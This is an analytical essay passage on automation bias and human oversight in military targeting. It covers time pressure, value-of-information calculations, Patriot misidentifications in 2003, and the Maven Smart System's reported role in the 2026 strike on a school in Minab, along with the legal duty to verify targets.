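Time pressure could make people rely on a machine more or less. Someone with no time to check may accept whatever the machine recommends, or may stick to a first impression and ignore the recommendation. Ohlund wanted the DASH-3 crews to feel that they had to decide "right now", but DASH-3 can't show which happened because the published results include no comparison with crews who had plenty of time. The results also don't show how much haste and unfamiliar problems each contributed to the 52% of human plans that were unviable.

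The experiments already described give only indirect evidence on whether speed helps. The aircraft-identification study gave all participants only seconds and had no unhurried comparison group. In the meal experiment, the forced pause both added time and withheld the advice, so it can't isolate the effect of time.

Relying more on the machine under time pressure can be reasonable. In the earlier example of an analyst who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time, the machine is right in 59% of their disagreements. If haste lowers the analyst's accuracy to 60% and leaves the machine's unchanged, the machine is right in 79% of disagreements, so the analyst should defer to it more often. In an experiment that measured only how often people agreed with the machine, this sensible change would look like automation bias.

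A useful experiment would vary both the deadline and whether the advice is correct, then count switches to right and wrong answers separately. If time pressure increased both equally, people would just be deferring more. If it mainly increased switches to wrong answers, they would be losing the ability to catch mistakes, and a commander who wanted human oversight would have to give them more time.

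### When speed is worth having

A faster decision helps only if the situation would have changed in the meantime, or if the time saved goes to something else. Suppose the coastguard needs 2 minutes to detect and label a vessel, 16 minutes to plan a response and 60 minutes to reach it. Cutting the planning to 8 seconds shortens the whole cycle from 78 minutes to 62, or by 20%. If the vessel will leave the coastguard's waters in 70 minutes, the coastguard will reach it in time only with the faster plan. If it will stay for two hours, either plan will do, and the slower one may be better. In military planning, too, speeding up one step shortens only part of the process. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that writing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that anyone can carry out.

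The cost of waiting can be compared with the value of another look. With the figures used earlier, a camera check on a flagged vessel brings an average net gain of 9.6. Now suppose that a flagged vessel has a 2% chance of slipping away in each minute of delay. Since 47% of flags are right, and losing a smuggler costs 80 more than inspecting one, each minute of delay costs

0.02 × 0.47 × 80 ≈ 0.75

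The check is therefore worth making if it takes less than about 13 minutes. Near the edge of the coastguard's waters, where the chance of escape might be 20% a minute, the limit falls to just over a minute.

A fast machine can also give people more time to think. People in DASH-3 took about 19 minutes to write their plans, and the software took less than one. A crew that kept to the old timetable would have about 18 minutes left, enough to check 36 plans at 30 seconds each. The crew loses that time if the commander sends it six times as many problems, and the accounts of MASH present such an increase as the benefit.

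On the strait, software can do most of the watching and labelling, provided that people still check a random share of the vessels it doesn't flag. It can also carry out actions that are easy to undo, such as turning a camera. Boarding a vessel is harder to undo, so an analyst with a separate source of information should approve it. If a vessel is about to get away, the software could launch a boat before the analyst has approved the boarding. The analyst could then check the flag during the boat's hour-long journey and recall the boat if necessary. But more than half of all flags are wrong, so launching a boat for every flag would soon leave none available.

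## What has happened when such loops were used in war?

Armed forces have used software that labels a target and prepares to fire at it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules for that category were very broad because they covered many types of missile worldwide. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had no link to the wider picture of air traffic, and they had about a minute to decide. The board thought the system would probably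 have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

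### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran in 2026, covers much more of the cycle. The company Palantir now supplies it as the main platform for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to its surveillance data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around possible targets. A user can confirm the label, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen. According to Defense One (2026), the system also searches military databases, including those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, for potential targets.

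CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. In an earlier exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but these figures measure output and don't include an error rate.

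In the best-known accuracy figures, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times, which cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The image-recognition programs have probably improved since then. A single accuracy figure also combines missed targets with false alarms, which have very different consequences when the next step is a missile strike. These figures measure whether the software recognises an object in a picture, while the problem at Minab was a database entry about a building whose location was already known.

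### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

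Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, when EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) describes this as the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility.

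In Boyd's terms, observation had mostly worked. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt beside walls painted blue and pink. An American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. Investigators found that nobody had seen the note and that the relevant systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

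The error occurred during orientation. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the school a military target when Central Command received it. The agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, which may be why the record was so old. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for attack on the first day.

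Central Command's officers used the old record to create the coordinates for the strike. They were responsible for checking what the agency sent them, and when a record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to consult newer imagery. The New York Times notes that such checks sometimes don't happen in the opening days of a war. Bloomberg's sources said some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

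Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 had called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Over two eight-hour days, ten people could spend nearly ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend less than a minute on each.

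The UN mission counted two missiles in the strike, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written soon afterwards, counted three. According to that analysis, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first hit and began calling parents, and the second missile struck that room. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone looked at the result of the first hit before the next missile arrived. If all the missiles had been committed in advance, the feedback in Boyd's diagram would have come too late to save anyone.

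### Old data, human error or too much trust?

The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to the kind of human error common in war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing new photographs with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the label.

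Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have compared the images or found the school online. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But Albergotti is describing what software could have done, and if Bloomberg's later account is right, Maven processed the old record and still recommended the site.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because trusting a machine too much is also a human error. In both, the record was wrong and nobody corrected it in time. They differ on whether Maven made the correction less likely. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg had not reported otherwise, and his comment doesn't show whether that person had good reason to believe the recommendation.

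The danger here is the double counting described earlier. If Maven took the military label from the agency's database, its recommendation was not a second source, though a hurried officer could easily treat it as one. Just Security suggests that software could give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". A military lawyer's review would have had the same weakness if the lawyer relied on the agency's label, so several people could approve a target in turn and still provide only one check.

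The same kind of mistake has happened without modern AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to the New York Times. Belgrade shows that people can trust a bad record without Maven, but Maven may still have made a difference at Minab, where staff had far more targets to check and a tool that let them work much faster.

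### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 adds that, in case of doubt, they must presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security explains that the duty to verify is recognised as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. American doctrine also requires targeting officers to use current data and review all sources instead of simply accepting an inherited label.

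What counts as feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security finds it hard to see how this strike could meet the standard, because the building didn't move, American forces could observe the area, and the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

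A rough calculation supports checking old records against recent images. Suppose one old record in 500 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, and each check takes ten minutes. Finding one such mistake would then take about 83 hours on average. That is only two weeks' work for one person, and it could prevent a strike like the one at Minab. The check has a high value of information because it can change the decision and the loss from a mistake is so large. Checking every target on the first day's list would have taken about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day.

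Just Security argued in the spring that a mistake based on an old record would not be a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, because the statute requires intent and knowledge. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. But in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

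Reports of the mission's finding disagree on which war crime it meant. EconoTimes quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes it as launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians. Either offence would make the United States responsible for more than an unlucky mistake, but neither depends on whether Maven or a person first proposed the school as a target.

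### What the military changed

The Yeshiva World, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, and that Central Command has tightened its reviews. The table sorts the main changes by whether they affect which data people and software use or how far people should trust the result.

| Reported change | Which question it addresses |
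|---|---|
| More open-source information about civilian activity near targets | Selecting data |
| Stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone approves a strike | Selecting data |
| Maven re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies | Both: it brings in other evidence and identifies recommendations to doubt |
| Maven helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian | Mainly trust, because analysts must decide when to believe this new output |

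Most of the changes concern data, which is where the error was. A comparison with recent images or a search for the school's name could have exposed the old label. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list and nobody updates the database, the wrong label can return on the next list or mislead someone who uses another system.

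The new flags also bring back the problem of rare targets. Suppose two of 1,000 proposed sites are civilian, and Maven flags 90% of such mistakes and 5% of correct records. It would raise about 52 flags, of which only two would be right. An officer should check all 52, but might give up after thirty false ones. The other 948 sites would have no flag, and a hurried officer could easily treat that as clearance. If Maven both recommends targets and checks them using much the same data, its checks may also miss the mistakes in its recommendations.

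The published accounts don't mention any test of whether staff have become better at judging when to rely on Maven. The Pentagon could run one by planting sites with known errors in a training list, which would show whether human approval catches any of the errors. The organisers of DASH-3 could have done the same with plans. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

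### Maven's first years

American forces used Maven's image recognition long before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was watching his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

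A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, since its presence on a road could not establish that. At Minab people had evidence about the building and didn't use it, whereas in Syria they acted without the evidence they needed about who was in the vehicle.

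Shabibi also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived at an American base in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose as AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. These findings are useful evidence against the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, since people who make that claim should be able to show fewer civilian casualties, but they are much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase.

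Outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven, mainly because the number of strikes that used it is still classified. Comparing the years before and after Maven arrived would also pick up the effects of other changes. In March 2017, nine months before it arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have increased civilian harm on its own. Changes in the fighting, or in how thoroughly people recorded casualties, could also have raised the number of recorded casualties.

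Counting harm per strike would help separate some of these causes, but it could also hide part of Maven's effect. Suppose one strike in ten harms civilians. If faster targeting raises strikes from 20 to 40 a year, the number that harm civilians rises from two to four, while the rate stays at 10%. A commander would want the rate to judge whether the software identifies targets accurately, but people living under the strikes have more reason to care about the total.

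### What a single case can establish

The Minab case alone is enough to show that a wrong label can get through a process with several agencies, human approval and modern software, even when the information needed to correct it is easy to find. It also gives investigators specific faults to look for elsewhere, such as notes that don't reach the target database.

The strike on the school in Minab can't be used to calculate an error rate. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, but nobody knows how many other strikes relied on wrong records. Journalists and UN investigators examined Minab closely because so many children died. A missile that hit an empty warehouse with an equally outdated label might never attract attention.

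Even a complete count that found only one such mistake would leave the error rate very uncertain. If each strike had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a civilian site because of an old record, the chance of at least one such hit among 13,500 strikes would be 74%. If the chance per strike were one in 50,000, it would still be 24%. One such hit is therefore compatible with both a fairly careless process and a much more careful one.

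One case also can't show what would have happened without Maven. Staff might have checked a shorter list properly and found the school, or they might have trusted the agency's label as their predecessors did in 1999. The sources who blame over-reliance were close to the review, so their account is worth taking seriously, but they are describing one strike whose outcome they already knew. Interviews after a disaster can show that officers trusted the list, but not easily how often the same trust led them to accept correct targets, or whether they would have checked more without Maven.

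To answer these questions, the Pentagon would need a record of what Maven recommended for each strike, which sources it used and what people checked before they approved it. Independent reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of strikes, including ones that drew no complaint, and a sample of targets that people rejected. It isn't clear that the military even records what Maven recommended. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.
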